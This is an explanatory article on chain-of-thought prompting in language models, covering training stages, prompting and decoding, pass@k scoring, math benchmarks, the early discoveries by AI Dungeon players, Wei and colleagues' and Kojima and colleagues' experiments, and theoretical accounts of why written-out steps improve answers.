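# Chain-of-thought prompting and self-directed reasoning in language models: what counts as a bootstrapped capability

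## How language models are trained, prompted and tested

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and estimates what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Models often do better on multi-step problems, such as arithmetic word problems, when they write out intermediate steps before the answer. Researchers call these written steps a chain of thought. At first, people had to ask for the steps with an instruction or examples. Later models wrote them without being asked, and developers began to train models on the models' own successful attempts. Raschka (2026) observes in *Building Reasoning Models from the Ground Up* that by late 2026 almost all current models were "reasoning models" or offered a reasoning mode.

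Whether a language model can be said to have taught itself to reason depends on what went into it at each stage of its development and on how testers measured its output.

### Tokens and the stages of training

A model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are short chunks such as a common word, a piece of a rarer word, a punctuation mark or a run of spaces. The model's designers choose its vocabulary, the list of possible tokens. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) found that GPT-3's vocabulary wasted many tokens on the blank space in computer code. For its successor Codex, OpenAI's programming model, they added tokens for runs of spaces of different lengths, which cut the number of tokens needed for the same code by about 30%.

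A language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the tokens so far. A simple procedure picks one token and adds it to the end of the text, and the model repeats the computation on the longer text. Language models generate all their text this way, and the procedure has no step for deleting earlier tokens. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, saw this as a serious weakness in mathematics, because a solution that went wrong early quickly became unrecoverable. Some later models notice a mistake and write a correction after it.

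Training sets the model's weights, the millions or billions of adjustable numbers that determine those probabilities. In pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and at each position adjust the weights to give the token that came next slightly more probability. Nobody has to label the text or specify what skill the model should learn from it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models whose data and intermediate versions the Allen Institute for AI published in full. These models were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, roughly twenty times the 300 billion that the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives for GPT-3.

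In mid-training, the next stage, the model still predicts the next token, but on a smaller and more carefully chosen mix of data, often heavy in mathematics and code. *OctoThinker* (2025) traces the term to an OpenAI job description from mid-2024, and *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that it still lacks a standard definition. Olmo 3's mid-training used 100 billion tokens, under 2% of the pretraining total. The stage matters more to the origin of reasoning than that share suggests, because Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instructions and "thinking traces" (written-out reasoning) to prepare the model for later training.

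Training on text prediction produces a base model, which continues text rather than answering questions. Given an exam question, it may well write another, because exam papers list one question after another. A base model has not been trained specifically to solve tasks, but its training text may have included many worked solutions, and the text used to train Olmo 3's base model certainly did.

Post-training turns a base model into a model most people would want to use. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example responses. They may then show it pairs of better and worse responses and shift it towards the better ones, and they may finish with reinforcement learning. A chat model is one that has had enough post-training to answer a question when given one. Ettinger and colleagues post-trained the same base model in three ways. Olmo 3 Instruct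 gives short, direct replies, while Olmo 3 Think writes a long stretch of reasoning first. For Olmo 3 RL-Zero, they applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without any example responses, which makes it much easier to see where a new behaviour could have come from.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task several times and a check scores each attempt. For a mathematics problem, the check can be as simple as comparing the final answer with an answer key. A training algorithm, such as GRPO, which is common for reasoning models, then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more probable and low-scoring ones less probable, and the cycle repeats with new attempts. Nobody has to supply a worked solution, and the training reinforces text the model wrote itself. However, the score provides very little information. It may indicate only whether an attempt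 was right or wrong, and if every attempt at a problem fails, the algorithm has no success on that problem to reinforce.

### Prompts

A prompt is the text that a user or tester gives the model to continue. It can be a question, an instruction or several pages of material. A few-shot prompt puts worked examples before the real task. For example, if a prompt lists "box: boxes" and "city: cities" and ends with "knife:", the most likely continuation is "knives", even though the prompt contains no instruction to form plurals.

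In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) made this approach famous with GPT-3. They compared zero-shot prompts, containing only an instruction, with one-shot prompts, which add an example, and few-shot prompts, which typically include 10 to 100. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3%, 68.0% and 71.2% respectively. The weights were identical throughout, so changing the prompt produced the gain of about seven points. The gain also depended on knowledge in the weights, because a few dozen questions with their answers can hardly contain the facts that the other questions ask for.

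This is usually called in-context learning, but Brown and colleagues left open in a footnote whether a model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one from its training. For plurals, recognition is surely the better guess. The answer is less obvious for another of their tests, in which GPT-3 had to use an invented word in a sentence after a single definition. GPT-3 could only have got the word's meaning from the prompt, but it must have learned how to use a word from its definition during training.

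Small differences in wording can also affect scores, and not always in the expected direction. Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues run MathArena, a platform at ETH Zurich that tests models on mathematics. They report in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) that their first results for Google's Gemini 3 Flash were well below Google's own because their prompt included the phrase "think step by step", which led the model to stop reasoning too early. The phrase had been a standard way of raising scores for years. When they removed it, the model's scores rose significantly.

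### Picking the next token

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and a decoding method uses these probabilities to choose one. Suppose the model is given the unfinished sentence "Tom has 3 boxes of 4 pens, so the number of pens is" and assigns "12" a probability of 0.6, "7" (the sum instead of the product) 0.3 and "34" 0.1. Greedy decoding always chooses the most probable token, so it writes "12" every time. Sampling chooses a token at random according to the probabilities, so it writes "12" in about six runs out of ten.

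Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution before the draw. The procedure raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. For the pens this gives:

| Next token | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| 7 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 34 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

As T approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding, which is why people speak of "temperature 0".

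If the first two probabilities are swapped, so that "7" has 0.6 and "12" has 0.3, greedy decoding always gets the problem wrong. A tester who looked only at greedy output would conclude that the model cannot multiply 3 by 4, yet sampling gives the right answer in about three runs out of ten. Much of the argument about self-taught reasoning concerns cases like this, where the model can produce the right answer but another answer is more likely.

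### Counting attempts: pass@k

Testers therefore often allow more than one attempt. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. If each sample is correct with probability p, independently of the others, then each fails with probability 1 − p, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.1, this is 0.1 for k = 1 and 1 − 0.9^10, or about 0.65, for k = 10. A model that fails nine times out of ten will therefore, more often than not, solve the problem at least once in ten attempts. Chen and colleagues show three programming problems that Codex solved with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 per sample. For the hardest, the chance of at least one correct solution is about 5% with ten samples and about 39% with a hundred.

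In practice nobody knows p. The obvious remedy is to estimate it from some samples and put the estimate into the formula, but Chen and colleagues showed that this gives a biased result. Their alternative is to draw n samples, count the c correct ones, and work out what share of all possible groups of k samples contains at least one of them:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. If one sample in ten is correct and k is 5, the chosen half contains the correct sample half the time, so the estimate is 0.5. Putting p = 0.1 into the simple formula would have given 0.41.

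A score on a whole test is an average over problems, so two models can score the same with one attempt per problem and very differently with ten. For example, two models might each score 10% at pass@1. If the first has a 10% chance of solving each problem on every attempt, its pass@10 is about 65%. If the second always solves a tenth of the problems and never solves the rest, its pass@10 is still 10%.

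A high pass@k does not by itself make a model useful, because someone has to find the correct answer among the samples. On HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written programming problems with automatic tests, a fine-tuned version of Codex solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample. With 100 samples, it produced at least one working program for 77.5%. When Chen and colleagues instead selected a single program without running the tests, choosing the one with the highest average log-probability per token, the model solved 44.5%. Most of the gain from 37.7% to 77.5% therefore depended on an outside check.

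The two kinds of score can also move in opposite directions. Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 6 billion parameters, or weights, in repeated passes over the same school mathematics problems. Its success with a single temperature-0 answer rose almost throughout training, but its success with 100 guesses at temperature 0.7 peaked within the first few passes and then fell sharply. They attributed the fall to overconfidence, which had made the model's guesses too alike to cover the possible solutions. Claims that training has improved a model should therefore probably specify k, the number of guesses allowed.

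### The test sets

Three sets of mathematics problems turn up again and again in the research on reasoning, largely because a program can check their final answers.

- GSM8K, from Cobbe and colleagues, has about 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, about 1,000 of them reserved for testing.
- MATH-500 is a selection of 500 problems from MATH, a set of 12,500 high-school competition problems that *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) introduced.
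- AIME is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, which the Mathematical Association of America (MAA) describes as 15 questions in three hours for students who did exceptionally well in an earlier round, with whole numbers from 0 to 999 as answers.

Researchers usually pool the two AIME papers of a year into 30 problems, so each problem is worth more than three percentage points, and small differences between models mean little. Random guessing can also inflate scores when a model gets many tries. AIME answers are integers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 0.1% chance of solving a given problem in one try (pass@1), but a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 1,000 tries (pass@1000).

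The older test sets no longer separate the best models. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a test saturated when the leading models score so close together, near the ceiling, that chance could explain the differences. They found high or very high saturation in 29 of the 60 tests they studied. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) reports that the strongest models are also close to the ceiling of MATH-500. The developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no score on it. Dekoninck and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 reached 97% on the 2026 AIME exams, and they have replaced competition problems with questions from new research articles. They still consider the old sets useful for testing smaller models and new training methods. Much of the work on self-generated reasoning falls into these categories,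 since it often uses small models and compares the same model before and after some training.

Such a comparison is only reliable if it is known what the model had already learned. Ettinger and colleagues criticize the leading open research on reinforcement learning for starting from models whose developers do not disclose the pretraining or mid-training data. They point out that if test problems were in those data, rewards unrelated to correctness can work as well as real ones, and that in some studies a better prompt template improved results more than the reinforcement learning did. In every case where a model starts to do something nobody showed it, the question is therefore what it had already learned, what it was given, and what it worked out.

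## Chain-of-thought prompting and its first results

### A discovery in a text adventure game

In July 2020, early users of GPT-3 noticed that it could solve arithmetic problems it usually got wrong if a fictional character talked through them step by step. Some used OpenAI's programming interface, and others played AI Dungeon, a text adventure game in which a language model continues the story from whatever the player types, and whose "Dragon" setting ran on GPT-3. Gwern (2021) recounts in *NN Inner Monologue* that players who just asked for the answer found that GPT-3 failed most simple problems, such as multiplication, but they did better when they started a dialogue with a character and had the character work the problem out.

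The earliest records of chain-of-thought prompting are informal. Gwern's *'inner monologue (AI)' directory* lists two tweets dated 17 July 2020 and anonymous threads from the image board 4chan, in which players talked to Holo, a "wise wolf", or used a scene with Lilly, a character from the visual novel *Katawa Shoujo*. None of this was a controlled test. Players could ask for a new continuation when they disliked one, so a screenshot of a correct answer is in effect a pass@k result (at least one correct answer in k attempts) with an unknown k. The technique did turn out to work, though, and according to Gwern several groups, some of them academic, later rediscovered it.

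In *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Robertson (2020) went beyond a single sum and asked GPT-3 how to add up a list recursively (handling one item, then applying the same procedure to the rest). Robertson also mentioned that the answer had two steps. GPT-3 proposed a rough procedure, explained part of it badly and recovered after more questions. Robertson then ran two separate sessions, one to pick out the first item and one to keep a running total, and combined their results. The method worked slowly on a toy example, but GPT-3 struggled with larger additions.

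It is unclear how much credit GPT-3 deserves for this. Robertson supplied the hint about two steps, asked the follow-up questions and decided how to divide the work between the sessions. One reader replied that people would tend to share the examples in which the human's contribution was hardest to see, though the reader thought this was happening only a little here. The same concern applies to nearly every later claim that a model worked something out for itself.

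Gamers seem to have been the first to get the effect from GPT-3, well over a year before the best-known academic paper. But Alex Reisner, the journalist who told the 4chan story in The Atlantic in April 2026, goes too far when he says that the AI industry is just copying a trick that gamers invented. Researchers were training models to write out their steps before GPT-3 existed, and developers train current reasoning models to produce such steps, which no player of AI Dungeon could do. By May 2026, one of OpenAI's reasoning models had solved a famous open problem in mathematics in a single attempt, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026).

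### Written-out steps in earlier research

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) credit Ling, Yogatama and colleagues (2017) with pioneering the use of ordinary language for the intermediate steps in solving mathematical word problems. Most other work on such problems translated them into a formal language, such as equations or small programs. Ling and colleagues instead trained a model from scratch to write a rationale, a short explanation in words, that led to the answer. Cobbe and colleagues (2021) took the same approach with GSM8K, a larger collection of written solutions, but fine-tuned a pretrained model.

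In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to computation by having language models write intermediate results into a "scratchpad" before the final one. To predict the output of a Python program, for example, the model first wrote down what each line did to the program's variables. Wei and colleagues report that this worked better than predicting the output directly, and that models with scratchpads could add numbers of up to ten digits and evaluate polynomials.

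When a model learns to write solutions from thousands of human solutions, the source of the ability is clear. Such training requires people to write out every explanation, which takes far more work than supplying an answer. Few-shot prompting avoided that work, but it did poorly on problems that needed several steps, and larger models often did not do much better. Wei and colleagues combined the two approaches by putting a handful of written solutions into the prompt without changing the model's weights.

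### Eight worked examples

The experiment compared two prompts. The standard prompt contained eight arithmetic questions, each followed by its answer. The chain-of-thought prompt added a few sentences of working before each answer. Wei and colleagues wrote the working by hand and did not tune its wording. They used the same eight examples for four collections of word problems. For a fifth, the multiple-choice algebra collection AQuA, they used four examples from its training set. They decoded greedily, with one answer per problem.

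"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" opens with a question about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The prompt includes a similar question about tennis balls as a worked example. When the example gives only its answer, the model answers 27. When the example also shows the working, the model writes that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answers 9.

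Wei and colleagues tested five model families: OpenAI's GPT-3 and Codex, and Google's LaMDA, PaLM and UL2. The largest model in each family scored as follows on GSM8K.

| Model | Parameters | Answer only (%) | With working (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL2 | 20 billion | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |
| Codex | not stated | 19.7 | 63.1 |

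With eight examples in its prompt, PaLM scored 56.9%, narrowly above the previous record of 55%. Cobbe and colleagues had set that record by fine-tuning GPT-3 on thousands of solutions and training a second model to pick the best of many attempts. These scores are now only of historical interest, but the size of the jump made the method famous.

The GPT-3 in this table is a later version than the 2020 original. Wei and colleagues presumed it was an InstructGPT model, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions, so post-training could explain part of its gain. PaLM is better evidence about base models because Google had trained it only to predict text, and its score still tripled.

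The gain depended heavily on how many steps a problem needed. MAWPS, another of the five collections, includes a subset of problems that need only one operation, such as adding 7 bottle caps to 7 others. On these, PaLM scored 94.1% with or without chain-of-thought prompting, and GPT-3 fell slightly with it, from 90.9% to 88.8%. On the subset that needs several operations, PaLM rose from 42.2% to 94.7% and GPT-3 from 33.8% to 91.7%. The easy problems left little room for improvement, but the contrast also fits the simplest explanation of why the method helps, which is that the model no longer has to do several steps at once.

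Outside arithmetic, the results were more mixed. PaLM improved from 80.5% to 95.4% at judging whether sentences about sports were plausible, beating an unaided sports enthusiast who scored 84%. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, PaLM gained less than two points and GPT-3 lost six.

Two artificial tasks gave cleaner results. In one, the model had to join the last letters of the words in a name, so that "Amy Brown" becomes "yn". In the other, it had to say whether a coin was still heads up after a series of people had either flipped it or left it alone. PaLM solved nearly all the two-word names with chain-of-thought prompting and under 8% without it. When the examples showed only two-word names, it solved 94.8% of three-word names and 63.0% of four-word names. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the examples showed the whole method, but the model had to apply it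 to names longer than any in the prompt.

### Why size mattered

Wei and colleagues write that the method gives gains only for models of around 100 billion parameters, and call it an "emergent" ability, one that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from smaller models. Later researchers disputed whether such abilities really appear so suddenly. The detailed results in the same paper are already less tidy than that summary:

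| Model | Parameters | GSM8K, answer only (%) | GSM8K, with working (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| LaMDA | 68 billion | 5.7 | 8.2 |

PaLM's GSM8K score tripled at 62 billion parameters, well below the supposed threshold, and its score on MAWPS problems with several operations rose from 7.3% to 73.7%. LaMDA, slightly larger at 68 billion, gained only 2.5 points on GSM8K, so parameter count cannot be the whole explanation. Wei and colleagues caution that larger models usually differ in other ways, such as the amount of computation used to train them.

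Chain-of-thought prompting made the smallest models worse. They wrote fluent working that made no sense, and often repeated themselves or never reached a final answer. Some of their errors were in arithmetic. When Wei and colleagues used a Python program to recalculate the equations in UL2's working, its score on all of MAWPS rose from 19.1% to 42.7%, so it had set up many problems correctly but miscalculated the answers. The same correction added only 0.2 points for the largest version of PaLM.

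To see what larger models did better, the team read 45 wrong solutions by the 62-billion-parameter PaLM. They attributed 20 to misunderstanding the question, 18 to a single missing step and 7 to other faults. The largest PaLM corrected a substantial share of each kind. One problem was to find how many 6-inch pieces could be cut from 4 feet of wire. The smaller model multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24, while the larger one first converted the feet to 48 inches and got 8.

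All these models received the same eight examples, none of which explains how to convert feet to inches. The larger model must have learned what it needed for the wire problem during training, not from the prompt, although it showed little sign of this under standard prompting.

### Equations, dots and late explanations

A chain of thought changes several things at once. It gives the model an equation to solve, it makes the answer longer, and it may bring relevant knowledge to the fore. Wei and colleagues tried to separate these effects with ablations, experiments that remove or replace part of a method to find out which part matters. Each ablation altered what the examples showed between the question and the answer:

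- an equation and nothing else;
- a row of dots, as many as there were characters in the equation;
- the full working, but placed after the answer.

They ran all three on LaMDA's 137-billion-parameter version, with these results on GSM8K and three easier collections of word problems:

| What the examples showed | GSM8K | SVAMP | ASDiv | MAWPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5 | 29.5 | 40.1 | 43.2 |
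| Equation, then answer | 5.4 | 35.1 | 45.9 | 50.1 |
| Dots, then answer | 6.4 | 28.0 | 39.4 | 41.3 |
| Answer, then working | 6.1 | 30.7 | 38.6 | 43.6 |
| Working, then answer | 14.3 | 36.7 | 46.6 | 57.9 |

The equation-only prompt produced most of the gain on SVAMP and ASDiv, where problems need only one or two steps, but it didn't help on GSM8K. Wei and colleagues think GSM8K questions are too hard to turn directly into an equation. In their example, Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of a ping-pong game and 25% more points in the next 20. With the equation-only prompt, LaMDA wrote 4 + 20 × 0.25, mistakenly taking a quarter of the minutes instead of the points. The equation equals 9, which is the correct answer, but LaMDA also miscalculated it and answered 6. When prompted to show its full working, it first found the 5 points scored in the second period and then added the 4 from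 the first.

The dots were a test of whether the model benefited just from more computation, since it does a fixed amount of work for each token it writes. They made no difference, which is good evidence that a delay before the answer isn't enough by itself. It is weaker evidence against the benefit of extra computation in general, because LaMDA had presumably never been trained to use dots for anything.

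Moving the working after the answer is the most informative of the three changes, although it makes the prompt slightly unnatural, since each answer comes before its own calculation. The prompt contains the same questions, explanations and answers as the successful one. It did not help, as it should have if the examples worked mainly by reminding the model of relevant knowledge. On joining last letters, LaMDA scored zero, compared with 77.5% when the working came first. LaMDA benefited from the worked examples only when it wrote out its own working before answering.

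### Reading the working

Wei and colleagues also read a sample of LaMDA's GSM8K solutions to check whether correct answers came from correct reasoning. Of 50 solutions with the right answer, nearly all were logically and mathematically sound. Two were right by coincidence according to the main text, but only one according to the appendix. In the appendix's example, the problem asks how many of 36 penguins are left after a third go swimming and another third go into a cave. The model calculated that each group had 12 penguins, then gave 12 as the answer without subtracting the two groups from 36.

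They sorted 50 solutions with wrong answers by what it would take to repair them:

| Repair needed | Share of wrong solutions |
|---|---|
| Correct the arithmetic only | 8% |
| Put the right numbers in the equations | 16% |
| Add one missing step | 22% |
| Rewrite substantially | 54% |

Nearly half were therefore close to correct, which a score based on final answers does not show. The finding that right answers had sound working may not carry over to other tests. Picking the right option out of two or five by luck is easier than reaching the right number, and Wei and colleagues warn that models more often reached right answers through faulty reasoning on tests with so few options. They also leave open whether a model that writes such steps is "actually reasoning".

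### "Let's think step by step"

Later in 2022, Kojima, Gu and colleagues showed in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that chain-of-thought prompting could work without the examples. They gave the model a question and began its answer with "Let's think step by step". The model then continued the answer, usually with a chain of thought.

Without examples, the model had no format to copy for its final answer, so Kojima and colleagues prompted it twice. The first prompt produced the reasoning. The second repeated the question and the reasoning and added a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", which the model completed with a number. The researchers adapted this phrase to the type of answer, so the method still needed a little human help with the format.

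The instruction-trained GPT-3's accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on the MAWPS problems with several operations, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, not far below the 46.9% that Wei and colleagues had reached with eight examples. PaLM rose from 12.5% to 43.0% on GSM8K, so the effect did not depend on training to follow instructions. As with worked examples, small models gained little, and so did large models on questions about everyday knowledge.

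The sentence also worked on the artificial tasks. With it, GPT-3 correctly joined the last letters of four-word names 57.6% of the time, compared with 0.2% without it. GPT-3 had to come up with the method itself, whereas the examples in Wei and colleagues' version of this task spelled it out, so the model there might have been copying it.

Kojima and colleagues compared more than a dozen openings on the problems with several operations:

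| Opening of the answer | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Let's think step by step. | 78.7 |
| First, | 77.3 |
| Let's think about this logically. | 74.5 |
| Let's think | 57.5 |
| No opening | 17.7 |
| Don't think. Just feel. | 18.8 |
| Abrakadabra! | 15.5 |
| It's a beautiful day. | 13.1 |

The irrelevant sentences show that adding text was not enough to help the model. The most interesting entry is "First,", which is not an instruction. In ordinary writing it often comes before a list of steps, so a model trained to predict text will tend to supply one. The longer sentence doesn't mention arithmetic either, but it probably works in much the same way, by making a worked solution a more likely continuation than a bare number.

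### What the examples teach

If one sentence can produce most of the improvement that eight examples do, the examples may not be teaching the model how to solve the problems. Some of Wei and colleagues' own results also suggest this. Two other members of the team wrote new reasoning steps for the same eight questions, and LaMDA scored 15.5% on GSM8K with one version and 17.6% with the other, compared with 14.3% for the original. With problems and solutions that crowd workers had written for GSM8K, the score was just under 13%. All of these scores are at least roughly double the 6.5% from the standard prompt, so the details of the explanations mattered much less than their presence.

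Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, went further and made the explanations wrong. In one of the original examples, Leah has 32 chocolates and her sister has 42, and the question is how many remain after they eat 35. The correct working adds 32 and 42 and subtracts 35 to get 39. The altered working subtracts 32 from 42 to get 10, adds 35 to get 45, and then subtracts an unexplained 6, also arriving at 39. Prompts with invalid reasoning like this kept more than 80% of the performance of the correct ones, and the models still wrote coherent solutions. Performance fell much more when the steps were unrelated to the question or in the wrong order.

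Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022) reached a similar conclusion in *Text and Patterns* with PaLM, GPT-3 and Codex. They divided prompts into symbols (such as numbers), patterns (such as the form of an equation) and the surrounding text, and changed one at a time. Whether the patterns were factually correct made almost no difference. They suggest that the examples mainly show the model what kind of output to produce, while the text helps it apply knowledge about the situation in the question.

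The model's arithmetic must have come from training rather than the prompt, because examples with bad arithmetic evidently did not teach it bad arithmetic. The examples influenced which of its existing behaviors it used, leading it to write a few relevant steps in order and then the answer.

This conclusion is safest for school mathematics, which is common in the text that models train on. With less familiar tasks, the wording of the examples can matter a lot. On the coin problem, LaMDA scored 99.6% with one author's explanations and 71.4% with another's, where guessing would give 50%. Wei and colleagues also tried to get a model to reverse a list of five items. Two of them could not write a prompt that worked, but with a third's prompt the model solved the task perfectly. Someone who had seen only the first two attempts would have concluded that the model could not reverse a list.

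### Prompting by demonstration and by instruction

Both methods produce prompted reasoning, which is step-by-step reasoning that follows examples or an instruction in the input. In prompting by demonstration, the input contains solved problems with their working, as in Wei and colleagues' experiments. In prompting by instruction, the input contains a request for steps, or the start of them, but no solved problem. Kojima and colleagues' sentence is an example, as is "First,", though it is barely an instruction grammatically. The AI Dungeon players' dialogues are mostly of this kind too, since a character who explains things leads the language model to produce an explanation without showing it an example of one.

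Demonstrations and instructions can give a model different amounts of help. A demonstration may contain the method itself, as it did for joining last letters, and then whoever wrote it deserves some of the credit for a correct answer. An instruction such as "Let's think step by step" contains no method for any particular problem. On GSM8K, this instruction raised PaLM's score by about 30 points, compared with 39 for the eight demonstrations, although the two experiments had slightly different starting scores. Most of the improvement therefore didn't require a worked example.

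With either kind of prompt, the improvement disappears when the prompt is removed. Wei and colleagues concluded that standard prompting gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. Their own method also gives a lower bound, since a better prompt might always reveal more. It also requires a person to decide that a problem calls for written steps, while later models came to decide this without being prompted to.

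## What the written steps contribute to the answer

Everything in a language model's written steps comes from its weights or its prompt, so writing them out gives the model no new facts, and it is not obvious why they should improve the answer. The steps may make each part of a task easier to get right, connect facts that never appeared together in the training text, or let the model carry out a longer calculation. These explanations can all be true at once, but even then the steps a reader sees may not be the ones that produced the answer.

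### Longer calculations

Almost all current language models are transformers, neural networks with a fixed number of layers. To produce a token, the model runs through the layers once, in order. At each position in the text, a layer can use only what the layer below computed there and at earlier positions. If each step of a calculation needs the result of the one before, the number of layers limits how many steps the model can complete in one pass. When the model writes an intermediate result as a token, it reads that token back as input and can use all the layers again for the next step.

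Suppose five cards lie in a row, A B C D E, and someone swaps pairs of them according to a list. Which card ends up first?

| Positions to swap | Row afterwards |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 and 3 | B C A D E |
| 1 and 5 | E C A D B |
| 3 and 4 | E C D A B |

A model that writes down the row after each swap needs only the latest row and the next swap to continue, however long the list is. A model that answers immediately has to work out the combined effect of all the swaps within its layers. It could combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, reducing 1,024 swaps to one rearrangement in ten rounds. But longer lists need more rounds, and the number of layers is fixed.

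*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how the range of problems a transformer can solve depends on the number of tokens it may write before answering.

| Written steps, for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, which circuits of fixed depth can solve |
| About log n | At most the problems in L, which need very little working memory |
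| In proportion to n | Anything a finite-state machine can do, including the card problem |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P, which an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

The gains come from a construction in which the transformer simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, one step per token. A few steps hardly help, and Merrill and Sabharwal could not identify a concrete problem that a logarithmic number of steps would make solvable. The card problem is widely conjectured, but not proven, to lie outside TC⁰.

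Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, reached similar conclusions in a different way. They assumed the transformer rounds its numbers to a fixed precision after every operation, as real hardware does. Without written steps, such a model can solve only problems in AC⁰, a class even smaller than TC⁰. With T steps, it can reproduce any circuit of T logic gates by computing one gate per token and looking up the earlier results the gate needs.

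"Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems" reports experiments on small transformers trained from scratch on artificial problems. One problem was to combine a series of rearrangements of five items. Without a chain of thought, accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, no better than guessing a number from 1 to 5. The steps might have helped only by giving the model more to learn from, so another version was trained to predict the same intermediate results without reading them back in. Only the version that wrote the steps solved the task well. Adding numbers and taking the remainder after division was much easier without steps, because a model can add all the numbers in parallel. The coin puzzle from the original chain-of-thought experiments is also of this easier kind, because only the number of flips matters, not their order.

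Both sets of theorems concern what a transformer could compute with ideal weights. They do not show that training would produce those weights, and Li and colleagues designed the steps in their experiments themselves. The theorems also cannot fully explain the gains on school mathematics. A GSM8K problem takes two to eight operations, and large models have dozens of layers, so a single pass should have room for the whole calculation if the model had learned to do it that way.

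### Fewer mistakes per step

Even when a model can do a task without writing out the steps, it may not do so reliably. Suppose a problem has five steps, the model gets each right 90% of the time, and any error makes the final answer wrong. If the errors are independent, the model solves the problem with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If writing the steps down raises the success rate of each to 99%, that probability rises to 0.99⁵, or about 95%.

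By the same arithmetic, adding steps can make a chain less likely to succeed. If each of the five steps is split in two, the model must get each of the ten new steps right about 95% of the time to keep its overall success rate near 59%. A chain of a hundred steps, each with 99% accuracy, succeeds only 37% of the time. Breaking up a task therefore helps only if the smaller steps are easier by enough to offset their number, or if the model can catch and fix its mistakes.

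This account fits PaLM's results, which improved on word problems with several operations but not on those with one, though longer calculations would also explain that pattern. The two accounts differ in what they imply about the model without its steps. A model that succeeds 59% of the time without steps will get at least one correct answer in three attempts 93% of the time, so the steps only make an existing ability more dependable. On a long list of card swaps, a model without steps would be guessing, however many attempts it made.

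### Facts that never met in training

Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, looked to the training text to explain why written steps help. Their example is the question "What is the climate of France's capital?" On Wikipedia, a country's page usually names its capital and a city's page usually describes its climate, but the country's page rarely mentions the capital's climate. A model trained on such pages would do better to write "the capital of France is Paris" first, because the links from France to Paris and from Paris to its climate are both familiar from training.

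In terms of probability, the model has often seen A with B and B with C, but never A with C. If B carries all of A's influence on C, it can get from one to the other by adding up over the possible values of B:

P(C | A) = Σ P(C | B) P(B | A).

Suppose B is true 90% of the time when A is true, and C is true 80% of the time when B is true and 10% of the time when B is false. Then the chance of C, given A, is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. A model that has to answer directly has no examples of A and C together to use. Prystawski and colleagues found that their models tended to base their estimates on how common C was overall in this situation.

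They tested the idea on ten artificial networks, each with 100 binary variables that influenced one another. For each network, they trained a small transformer from scratch on a million samples. Each sample listed a few neighbouring variables with their values, and 25 pairs of strongly related variables never appeared together. The transformer then had to predict one member of such a pair from the other, either immediately or after generating other variables.

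Generating other variables first made the predictions much more accurate, but only when the training samples grouped variables that influenced one another. It did not help substantially when each sample included almost the whole network, and models trained on groupings from the wrong network didn't learn reliable links to chain together. Generating irrelevant intermediate variables did not help either. For pairs that had appeared together in training, models trained on local groups were almost perfect without any intermediate steps.

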